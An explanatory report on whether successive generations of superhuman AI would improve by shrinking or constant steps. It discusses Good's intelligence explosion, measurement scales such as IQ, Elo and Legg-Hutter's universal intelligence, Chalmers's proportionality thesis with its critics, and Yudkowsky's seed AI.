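# Would successive generations of greater-than-human intelligence improve by shrinking or constant steps?

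## What the question asks

If people build a machine more capable than any human, it may be able to build a better one, which may in turn build one better still. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and they call a resulting rapid rise in ability an intelligence explosion. Much of the debate is about whether such a rise would happen and how fast. A separate question is whether the amount by which each machine surpasses its maker would grow, shrink, or stay the same from one generation to the next.

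Gerhard Kessell-Haak raised the question in July 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. In posts titled *Re: The Singularity*, members were arguing about posthumans, the minds that might succeed humanity. Hal Finney (1998) had brought up the comparison that a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect. Kessell-Haak (1998) preferred to compare humans with chimpanzees, which have a simple sense of self, some communication and a little number sense. Humans have taken all of these much further, and he expected their successors to do the same with human abilities. Eugene Leitl (1998) was open to larger increases. Insects perceive and represent vastly more than viroids (scraps of infectious RNA, simpler than viruses), and Leitl saw no reason why similar increases could not be possible beyond the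 human level.

Kessell-Haak then asked which "iteration" of posthumanity people were talking about. If reasoning ability rises with every iteration, the insect comparison depends heavily on the answer. He found it difficult to believe that the first would be as far from humans as humans are from insects, but he was "not so sure" about the second.

Leitl replied on 23 July, "Real world is asynchronous, there are no iterations." He expected many kinds of self-copying systems, whose generation times would diverge if their complexity did. A generation of evolved software might take microseconds, while a generation of anything that rearranges matter might take minutes or hours. Evolution might converge on a very simple replicator and never produce anything much more complex, or it might produce individuals the size of stars. If each lineage has its own generation time, there is no single moment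 when posthumanity as a whole moves from its first iteration to its second.

That objection is fair for whole populations but weaker for a single line of descent. Nobody can say which generation of humanity is alive today, but anyone can count back to their mother, grandmother and great-grandmother. In the same way, one can count back from a machine to the machine that designed it, and then to that machine's designer. This is harder for a system that revises itself a little every hour, because any boundary between its generations is a convention.

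The idea of a chain of designers is older than the mailing list and is usually traced to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote, "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

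Good had already written about putting a good enough machine to work on a better one in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton" or better, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good does not specify the size of a step in any of these versions. The premise requires only that each successor be better, even if only slightly, but the conclusion that machines leave humans far behind requires the gains to add up to something large. In 1962 Good did consider a ceiling that would leave machines uninspired by the standards of gifted humans, and he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. He left open whether the gains above that level would stay the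 same size.

### Generations and increments

From here on, this report uses *generation* where Kessell-Haak uses "iteration". A generation is one mind in a series in which each mind either built the next or developed into it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, writes the series as AI₁, AI₂, AI₃ and also covers both a system that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system.

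An *increment* is the difference in ability between one generation and the next, on a stated scale. If Aₙ is the ability of generation n, the increment that follows it is

ΔAₙ = Aₙ₊₁ − Aₙ.

Two people can disagree about whether a series has constant steps because one measures them in *absolute* terms (points) and the other in *proportional* terms (percent), so a claim that steps are constant or shrinking means little unless its author specifies which. Starting from 100, adding 10 each time gives 110, 120, 130, while adding 10% each time gives 110, 121, 133.1. In the first series, the steps are constant in points but shrink in percent, and the tenth step, from 190 to 200, is a gain of only 5.3%. In the second, the steps are constant in percent but grow in points, from 10 to 11 to 12.1. Steps can also grow in points while shrinking in percent, as when a series starting at 100 rises by 10, 10.5,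 11 and then 11.5.

The size of each improvement also depends on how much work goes into it. A generation that spends a century on its successor may achieve a bigger step than one that spends a week, so the sizes of their steps are little evidence of which was the better designer. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore fixes either the improvement or the resources in its definition. A system shows positive "recursive gain" when the successor it helped to build is a more efficient improver, meaning that the successor needs less work for an advance of similar size, or gets a bigger advance from the same resources and the same information about the task. Recursive self-improvement then requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. A series with constant steps from constant effort would not qualify, even though each machine is better than the last. Forethought uses the term much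 more loosely and includes series whose gains soon fade, so two writers who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is under way.

### Shrinking steps, with and without a limit

In this example, every series starts with a mind at level 100, on a scale whose units are not yet defined, and its first step is 10. The table shows the level each kind of series reaches after a given number of generations.

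| Steps | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10% each time | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 259 | about 1.4 million | about 2.5 × 10⁴³ |
| +10 each time | 110 | 120 | 130 | 200 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … (10 divided by n) | 110 | 115 | 118.3 | 129.3 | 151.9 | 174.9 |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … (halving) | 110 | 115 | 117.5 | 119.98 | just under 120 | just under 120 |

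Constant steps of 10 grow without limit. Name any level, however high, and the series passes it after some finite number of generations.

If each step is instead half the size of the one before, the first covers half the distance from 100 to 120, and each later step covers half of what remains. The series gets ever closer to 120 but never reaches it. Each generation still improves on its maker, but by the hundredth the improvement is far too small for any test to detect.

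If the size of each step is 10 divided by its number, the steps are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, 2 and so on. These steps also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. Adding them in batches shows why. The third and fourth steps together add 5.8, the next four add 6.3, the next eight 6.6, and the next sixteen 6.8. Each batch has twice as many steps as the one before and adds at least 5, because a batch that ends at step 2m contains m steps, none smaller than 10/(2m). There is always another batch, so the total eventually passes any level.

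The series grows slowly, though. It gains about 29 points after 10 generations, 52 after 100 and 75 after 1,000. Gaining 100 points, which doubles the starting level, takes 12,367 generations. Forethought makes the same point with increments of 1/n, and adds that the total still grows without bound if the increments shrink somewhat faster, as 1/(n log n).

So shrinking steps do not by themselves make the series bounded. That depends on how quickly they shrink, and a very small difference in the rate can decide it. If each step is 10/n^1.01 instead of 10/n, the series has a limit of about 1,106. After a thousand generations it stands at roughly 172.5, against 174.9 for the series with no limit. Only a very precise test of ability could detect that difference, and it would be harder still to infer from it that one of the series is bounded. The early steps can be no help either. The halving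 series and the 10/n series both begin with steps of 10 and 5, so an observer who had seen two generations of each would have identical records, even though the first series never exceeds 120 and the second grows without limit. Forethought similarly concludes that measurements over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out explosive growth without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

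Whether Kessell-Haak's insect comparison holds depends on the size of the steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that humans stand at 100, insects at 50, and the first generation beyond humans at 110. With constant steps of 10, the fifth generation is as far above humans as humans are above insects. If the nth step is 10/n, the 83rd generation is the first to get that far. If each step is half the one before, no generation does, and the insect comparison is wrong about every posthuman. His hunch that the second generation might already be that far above humans requires either a second step larger than the first or a first step that covers at least half the distance.

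The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) draws the corresponding line in words, treating "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as different claims. The halving series fits only the first description. Nor does a bound have to be a low one. The limit of 120 comes from a first step of 10; with a first step of 1,000, and halving after that, the series would level off at 2,100, more than twenty times where it began. Someone who expects shrinking steps and a firm limit may still expect machines that leave people far behind, and someone who expects no limit may expect very little to happen for thousands of generations. (How long a generation lasts is a further matter. A thousand of them could take millennia or, at Leitl's speeds for evolved software, milliseconds.)

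### The answers people give

Some writers expect the steps to stay the same size or grow. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "Transcend Point" after which each gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large, or at least large enough to keep the process going. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave a formal argument that every generation improves by at least a fixed amount. Others expect the steps to shrink because early work uses up the easiest improvements and leaves the harder ones. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of responses to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a quantity for this decline, called "frontier hardness".

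Others think the first step beyond human intelligence differs from later ones. The philosopher Max More, in the same collection, suspected that it is unusually hard. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to Superhuman*, predicted that it would be part of a single "sharp snap upwards" that begins below the human level and ends well above it. Some also hold that the question has no answer until someone chooses a scale, since the same progress can be linear on one fairly natural measure and exponential on another.

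## How the distance between two minds could be measured

A ranking is enough to show that one mind is more capable than another, but showing that two steps in a series are the same size requires numbers whose differences are meaningful. Finishing times in a race have this property, but finishing places do not. The winner may beat the second runner by a tenth of a second, and the second may beat the third by a minute, though each gap is one place.

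An IQ score is more like a runner's place in a race than their time. The designers of a standard test give it to a large sample of people, rank the results, and assign scores so that they form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who outperforms 84% of the sample gets 115, someone who outperforms 97.7% gets 130, and someone who outperforms 99.87% gets 145. These scores are 15 points apart because the designers spaced them that way, so the equal gaps do not show that the three people differ by equal amounts of ability.

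IQ scores also rank people against one another, so the number of people limits how high a score can go. The top scorer among eight billion people would get about 195, and a score of 300 would belong to about one person in 10⁴⁰. Only around 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so no ranking of actual humans could give a machine an IQ of 300.

### Four chess players

Games offer a cleaner measure because the players can play each other. An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from their results, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose four chess players are rated at 400-point intervals and their games never end in draws.

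| Player | Elo rating | Odds of beating A | Expected score against A | Expected score against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 1,600 | 10 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| C | 2,000 | 100 | 99.0% | 9.1% |
| D | 2,400 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

(Player A's result against A is the result against an equally strong opponent, and likewise for D.)

The three steps are equal in Elo points, but each is ten times as large as the one before when measured in odds of beating A. The steps shrink when measured in expected score against A, from 40.9 percentage points to 8.1 and then 0.9. They grow from 0.9 to 8.1 to 40.9 in the last column, which gives the expected score against a stronger opponent. Shrinking steps on a test may therefore mean only that the test is too easy for the later entrants.

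An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of contests, the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent. In Forethought's August 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that some papers contrast chess with other fields on the grounds that chess programs improve only linearly. He finds it unclear whether the linear or the exponential description is better.

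### What survives a change of scale

The choice of scale matters a great deal to the argument that machines will go far beyond humans because each generation's gain is proportional to the last. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, concedes that if this argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. For example, a series that starts at 100 and grows by 10% each generation starts at 2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale and gains about 0.041 each generation. The proportional gain is constant on the original scale, but on the logarithmic scale it shrinks from 2.1% in the first generation to 1.0% in the fiftieth.

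Chalmers's remedy is to accept only measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough for his conclusion, that there will be AI of far greater than human intelligence, to mean what people take it to mean. This excludes perverse scales, such as one that puts a mouse just below Einstein. It helps less in choosing between a reasonable measure and its logarithm, because both give the same ranking and ordinary judgements are vague about the size of the gaps. Most people would rank a chimpanzee above a mouse and a human above a chimpanzee, but few have a settled view on which gap is bigger. Chalmers's formal definition also leaves the size of the gaps open, since a number measures a capacity if it is higher for whichever system has more of that capacity. He adds only in parentheses that one might also want the degrees to correspond.

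Every series of improvements has constant steps on some scale. In the previous section's series, the steps halve as ability goes from 100 to 110, 115, 117.5 and so on towards 120. The shortfall from 120 also halves, from 20 to 10, then 5, then 2.5. Measuring ability by the number of times the shortfall has halved gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever. Such a scale can make sense, since an engineer who halves a machine's error rate every year might well call that steady improvement.

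However, some rescalings do not change whether a series has a ceiling. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A measure and its logarithm are similar. If a series starts at 100 and gains 10 points every time, its natural logarithm rises by 0.095, then 0.087, then 0.080. These steps shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their total grows without bound, as in the 10/n series. People using the two scales will disagree about whether the steps are shrinking but agree that the series has no ceiling.

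The exception is a pair of measures where one can grow without limit while the other stays within a finite range. Ord's example is reliability. A system that makes one mistake in every 10 tasks is 90% reliable, one mistake in 100 makes it 99% reliable, and one in 1,000 makes it 99.9% reliable. The average time between failures can keep growing forever, but reliability can never exceed 100%. The time between failures could even become infinite on a particular date, which would only mean that the system had stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the black hole's edge that physicists decades later traced to the choice of coordinates.

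Which of two such measures to use depends on what people want from the system. If a thousand patients' lives depend on it, the move from 99% to 99.9% saves nine of them and the move from 99.9% to 99.99% saves about one more, so the steps shrink when measured in lives saved. For someone who wants a machine to carry out a long chain of tasks without a mistake, each move makes the typical error-free chain about ten times longer.

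### Yardsticks in use

Chalmers uses "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Where AI++ begins depends on whether one measures distance by subtracting or dividing. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human 100. By subtraction, the gap is 99, so AI++ begins at 199, and a series that starts at 100 and gains 10% each generation reaches it in 8 generations. By division, the human is 100 times the mouse, so AI++ begins at 10,000, and the same series takes 49 generations. With constant steps of 10, AI++ takes 10 generations by subtraction and 990 by division.

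Chalmers suggests treating each step as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. This measure allows constant steps to continue forever. But without a scale of intelligence, nobody can check whether a second mouse-to-human gap is as large as the first.

This yardstick is also hard to convert into a more familiar one, such as IQ. Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that scores rising by three points a decade would gain 90 points in 300 years, which he counted as AI+ at best. A score of 190 would put a person ahead of all but about one in a billion people today. That measures how rare the person is, but not how large the 90-point gain is as a fraction of the distance from a mouse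 to a human.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, uses differences among people instead. It defines superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. To measure these leads, the forecasters imagine drawing unlimited numbers of people from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths. They then convert the share of these people whom the AI outperforms into standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. If the best human in a field is 4 standard deviations above the median (about one person in 32,000), superintelligence begins at 12 (about one in 6 × 10³²).

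A bell curve has no end, so steps of one standard deviation can continue forever on this scale. Each step is a larger jump in rarity than the last, from one in 32,000 at four standard deviations to one in 3.5 million at five and one in a billion at six. But the method assumes that human births could, with enough attempts, produce someone as good as the machine. If the size of the skull or the speed of nerve cells rules that out, the machine outperforms 100% of the imagined people and its score is infinite, as its successor's would be, however much better the successor was.

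A ranking against actual people reaches its limit sooner. A 2023 Google DeepMind framework, as the AI evaluator METR summarises it, has five levels of general AI. The highest, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of skilled humans, so every generation after the first to reach it would share that level.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a higher standard by comparing AI with organisations. They define superintelligence as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that takes perhaps a tenth of the time. They hold the technology fixed because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the standard. Adding more experts could extend the scale indefinitely, but ten thousand extra experts may transform a small project and add almost nothing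 to a huge one, so equal increases in headcount need not produce equal gains in achievement.

### Legg and Hutter's universal score

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. Almost any task fits this description. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed each round, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads.

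Even within one environment, ranking two agents requires deciding how much early rewards count relative to later ones. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that earns 0.9 in every round and another that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, before finding a way to earn 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds, the first leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000, the second leads by 936 to 900. They solve this by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment already determines the relative weight of early and later rewards.

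They then combine the results from every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all these environments and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes environment μ. Simpler environments therefore count for more. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much.

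No environment gives a reward of more than 1, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1. Successive machines therefore cannot improve by constant steps for ever. They could gain 0.01 at most 100 times, for example. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, describe AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, as the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence. No computer can run AIXI, and real systems can only approach it from below. Successive machines could keep improving on this scale for ever, but their gains would have to shrink towards zero.

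This is a consequence of how Legg and Hutter built the scale, and it would hold even if each generation made discoveries that people valued more than the last. The weights reinforce the effect. If later generations master environments that take longer programs to describe, each success adds very little to the score. (A long description does not always mean a hard task. Legg and Hutter give the example of an elaborate environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does.)

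The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to cover a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Changing the weights could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

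### Ability per unit of input

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring performance alone, because a system can perform well through vast amounts of training. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. According to the online notes *chollet general intelligence test*, his measure compares the amount of generalisation a task requires with the knowledge the system already has, both built in and gained from experience. If two systems perform equally well on the same task, the one that started with less knowledge counts as more intelligent. Ord includes computing among the inputs that such a measure could count.

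Chollet expects the steps to shrink eventually. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually yields only marginal improvements. For example, if a learner needs 1,000 examples to master a task and each successor needs half as many, one example is enough after ten generations, and the number can't be halved again. Towell agrees that intelligence is unlike height but considers the post "mostly wrong". Theory supports Chollet at least on the use of data, since Genewein and colleagues report that the mathematics of AIXI gives a precise limit on how efficiently any intelligent system can learn from data.

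Other ratios have no such limit. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's full description. If the description stays the same length while the number of outputs grows without limit, the score also grows without limit. The score can then keep rising in constant steps forever, although each step requires the number of outputs to multiply by the same factor.

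### More than one ability

All of these scales put minds in a single line. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) denies that such a line exists. If it did, he argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence, and nobody has evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, far better than a human could, but it is much worse than a human at many other things. Kelly concludes that minds are bundles of different abilities and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also expects each of these abilities to have a limit, because no physical quantity is known to be infinite.

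Kelly's conclusion about ranking is too strong. If one mind is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it is ahead no matter how anyone weights the abilities. The AI Futures Project and Genewein and colleagues come close to this standard when they require a superintelligence to surpass people at virtually all tasks. Kelly predicts that no single system will do everything better than humans, but if one did, "smarter than humans" would have a clear meaning.

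His objection does much more damage to claims about the size of steps. Suppose that three successive generations score 100, 120 and 130 at programming, and 100, 105 and 120 at designing experiments. Each is better than the last at both, so their order is clear. But the steps shrink from 20 to 10 in programming and grow from 5 to 15 in designing experiments, while the average of the two scores rises by a constant 12.5. Real ability profiles are uneven too. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) treats human cognition as many distinct abilities, and Genewein and colleagues warn that AI progress may be jagged.

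Kelly also saw no evidence in 2017 that AI was improving exponentially on any measure. (The length of task that AI models can complete has since grown exponentially, as Ord notes.) When Kelly asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for such evidence, Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. But the difficulty is the same as with the chess programs, because the progress Kurzweil describes is linear in levels and exponential in computing.

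In response to Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion on that measure would still be enormously significant. He added that the argument might also work on a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise. His reply is a good answer to the charge that the conclusion would be empty, but it does not settle how big the steps are, because anyone can stretch or compress a human-centred scale as easily as any other.

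Chalmers had already restated his argument without the word "intelligence". His version uses two abilities. The first, such as programming, helps systems build successors that have more of it. The second, such as some form of reasoning, is one that people care about and that rises with the first. He considers it an open question how closely such abilities rise together in machines, and finds it more plausible that an explosion would extend to the capacity for science than to the capacity for happiness.

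Several recent models of AI progress likewise track efficiency rather than intelligence, meaning how much work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing. Efficiency has a natural unit, because a system that needs half the computing for the same job is twice as efficient, whether it is primitive or advanced. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion in efficiency or in the supply of labour, but do not model an explosion in intelligence. He argues that even with unlimited computing, today's kinds of AI might remain weak at tasks whose results nobody has a clear way to judge automatically.

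## The argument that every generation improves by at least a fixed amount

Good's argument requires only that each machine be better than its maker. The halving series meets that requirement but never gets past 120. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers restated the argument with a minimum size for each step, so that the gains must add up to a large total.

He calls the first AI+ in the series AI₁ and its creator, human or machine, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta). A machine counts as AI₂ only if AI₁ created it and it is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁, and the same rule applies to AI₃ and all the rest. The argument has three premises:

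1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. If any machine in the series exists, it will create the next one, unless a "defeater" prevents it.
3. If the series never ends, there will be AI++.

So AI+ will lead to AI++ unless a defeater prevents it. A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system from using its ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in having successors. Defeaters can end a series early, but they don't affect how large a step a machine could take if it tried.

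The first premise is true by definition. The third holds on any ordinary numerical scale, because steps that never fall below a fixed size eventually pass every level. So the argument depends on whether each machine can create the next.

Suppose humans have an intelligence of 100 and build a machine at 110, so δ is 10. The best machine they could have built is at 110 or higher. Chalmers assumes that a machine at least δ more intelligent than its creator can build something at least δ more intelligent than anything its creator could have built. The machine at 110 can then build one at 120 or higher, which can build one at 130 or higher, and so on.

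Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis*. The thesis is that increases in intelligence, or at least increases of a certain kind, always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is a much stronger claim than Good's, which requires only that a better designer can make a better machine. Chalmers's argument requires every extra 10 points in the designer to add at least 10 points to its best design. If they add only 5, the machine at 110 builds one at 115, which builds one at 117.5, and the result is the halving series again.

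### How the thesis could fail

Chalmers suggests three ways the thesis might be false. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Or design ability might not increase with intelligence.

The series could reach an upper limit without warning, after many generations of steady 10% gains. If each percentage gain were half the previous one, the slowdown would show up early. A series starting at 100 would go to 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and would never pass about 121.4. If extra intelligence did not improve design ability, the series could stop at its first machine. A machine at 110 that designed no better than its human makers could build another machine at 110, but nothing higher.

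Later in the paper, in a discussion of "structural obstacles", Chalmers explains why he still finds the thesis plausible. Physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but he sees little reason to think that humans are close to the limit, and he would be surprised if evolution had only recently reached it. He also considers whether more intelligent minds might be possible but beyond human ability to build, and replies that people can probably emulate physical systems such as brains and then improve on them.

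Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answers that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. As an example, he says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

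The example is weaker than it looks because it compares the ability of the designers with the importance of their products. Turing's computer was extremely important, but it was not a better designer than Turing, and the thesis is about designers who make better designers. The size of the gap between Turing and an average person also depends on the scale. It is small compared with the gap between a human and a mouse, but large when measured by how few people could have done what Turing did.

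The series could also reach a dead end. An engineer who makes only small changes to a design, keeping each one that helps, may reach a point where every small change makes it worse, even though much better designs exist. Programmers call this method hill-climbing and the dead end a local maximum. Chalmers thinks a dead end is less likely when a design can vary in an enormous number of ways, because there are more ways to improve it. He adds that an intelligent designer can "hill-leap" by spotting a promising but quite different design and going straight to it. This is a good reason to expect that a series would not stop at the first obstacle, but we can't infer from it how big the next step would be.

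The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) rejects the whole approach in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, arguing that it rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

### A limited number of steps

Chalmers offers a weaker version for readers who doubt that the thesis holds forever and for every possible mind. It requires only that some class of AI systems exists whose members can always build a better member of the same class, and that humans can build an AI+ in that class. The series also needs to continue only until it reaches AI++, and he suggests 100 generations as an example.

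If each generation improves by 10%, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. At 5% it takes 95, and at 2.5% it takes 187, which is too many. Reaching a hundredfold gain within 100 generations requires an average improvement of about 4.7% per generation.

A series with shrinking gains can still reach AI++, so the proportionality thesis need not hold as a general law. Suppose the first generation gains 10% and each later gain is 1% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and so on). The series would never exceed about 17,000 times its starting level, but it would achieve a hundredfold gain in 65 generations.

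This makes the objection that nothing improves forever much less effective against the argument. However, Chalmers does not say which class of systems he means. Claiming that its members can keep building better members asserts the proportionality thesis again, for fewer minds and a shorter time.

### McDermott's objection

In a response to the 2010 paper, the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require every machine to surpass its creator by at least δ. If δ is 10, a machine at 115 whose creator is at 110 is not an AI₂, so McDermott's series does not fit the argument's definitions.

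This makes the argument valid. If all three premises are true, there will be AI++, and no shrinking series is a counterexample. But refusing to call the machine at 115 an AI₂ does not help AI₁ build a better one. If 115 is the best AI₁ can do, there is no AI₂, and the premise that each machine will create the next is false. An argument with a false premise is unsound, so McDermott may turn out to be right that this one is unsound, but he would still have to show that real machines would improve by shrinking steps. Chalmers accepts that one can question the premise, and says only that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to do so.

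Chalmers had argued that human-level AI would lead to AI+ because people would probably create it by an "extendible" method, meaning one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott also objected to this step, arguing that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that the step requires only a small extension. To get from AI+ to AI++, he expects machines to keep finding new methods as they become more intelligent. This is a fair answer to the objection that any single method has a limit, but it assumes that machines will find new methods fast enough to replace the old ones.

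Chalmers suspected that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible. He believed it was possible mainly because the range of possible computations is vast, and it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting it.

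He also argued that speed and numbers could make up for small gains in intelligence. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thought such a being would be as far above humans as humans are above dogs, or even mice. But in 2010 he had stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence. By that rule, the being could have many of the effects of AI++ even if no step in the series had been larger.

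A teacher in the audience at Berkeley showed how much depends on the thesis by applying Good's argument to teaching. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but few people would expect the explosion. Chalmers pointed out that a teacher who is 10% better may not make pupils 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain may lead to diminishing returns. A defender of the original argument can reply that AI design differs from teaching in these respects, but the form of the argument does not support that claim about AI design.

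### One ability that grows and another that matters

Chalmers makes the thesis more precise in a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with two abilities. He calls the one that drives the series G and the one that people care about H. For any system x, G(x) is how much G it has, and G′(x) is the highest level of G in any system that x could create. G is "self-amplifying" if humans can create a system with more G than they have, and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G in every system that follows. So if one of these machines has 10% more G than another, the best system it could create must have at least 10% more G than the best system the other could create.

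Now let δ be the ratio between the G of AI₁ and the G of its human creators. AI₁ has δ times as much G as they do, so its best design must have at least δ times as much as theirs:

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).

Humans created AI₁, so the best they could create has at least as much G as AI₁. Therefore

G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁),

and repeating the reasoning gives G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀). With δ greater than 1, this grows without limit. The algebra is simple because the definition of "self-amplifying" already contains the proportionality thesis.

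Chalmers requires much less of H, only that it "loosely track" G. This means that for every level of H, however high, some level of G is enough to guarantee it. G can therefore grow steadily while H grows more and more slowly. Suppose that G starts at 10 and that each extra point of H requires squaring G, from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. If G grows by 10% a generation, the first extra point of H takes 25 generations, the next takes another 48, the next 97 and the one after that 193. If G were programming ability, say, and H were whatever people wanted the programs for, programming ability would keep growing by a constant proportion while the steps in H shrank towards zero. H still has no ceiling, just as in the series whose steps are 10 divided by n. If H did have a ceiling, as reliability does, it would not loosely track G.

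In Chalmers's example, a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G. At 10% a generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise in G. He warns that abilities that go together in humans may not go together in other systems. For some purposes, the machines in the series do not need H. A brilliant designer that was no happier than its predecessors, for example, might still be able to create very happy systems in addition to its successor.

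In this version of the argument, the series need not begin with humans. Chalmers notes that a system far below human intelligence could in principle start the series if it could improve itself or design something better, though he does not find it obvious that such a system exists. Yudkowsky analysed a system of this kind in 1998.

### The Transcend Point

Yudkowsky called a program that improves its own code a "seed AI". He described its growth using three quantities. *Power* is the amount of computing the program has. *Efficiency* is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power. *Intelligence* depends on both, and it also affects efficiency, because a more intelligent program is better at optimising its own code. In the short term power is fixed, so growth depends on the feedback loop between intelligence and efficiency.

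Suppose the program becomes slightly more intelligent and uses the gain to improve its code, which makes it more intelligent again. If each gain is enough to keep this process going, the program has reached the Transcend Point. If the gains dwindle to almost nothing, it has hit a bottleneck. Unless the problem lies deep in its design, the program may still get past the bottleneck through persistence, for example by searching for improvements ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed.

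After the Transcend Point, Yudkowsky expected the program to reach a "Singularity Point", where it could also increase its power by designing better circuits or manufacturing methods. He left open whether its power would then grow forever, become infinite in a finite time, or level off unimaginably far above that of humans.

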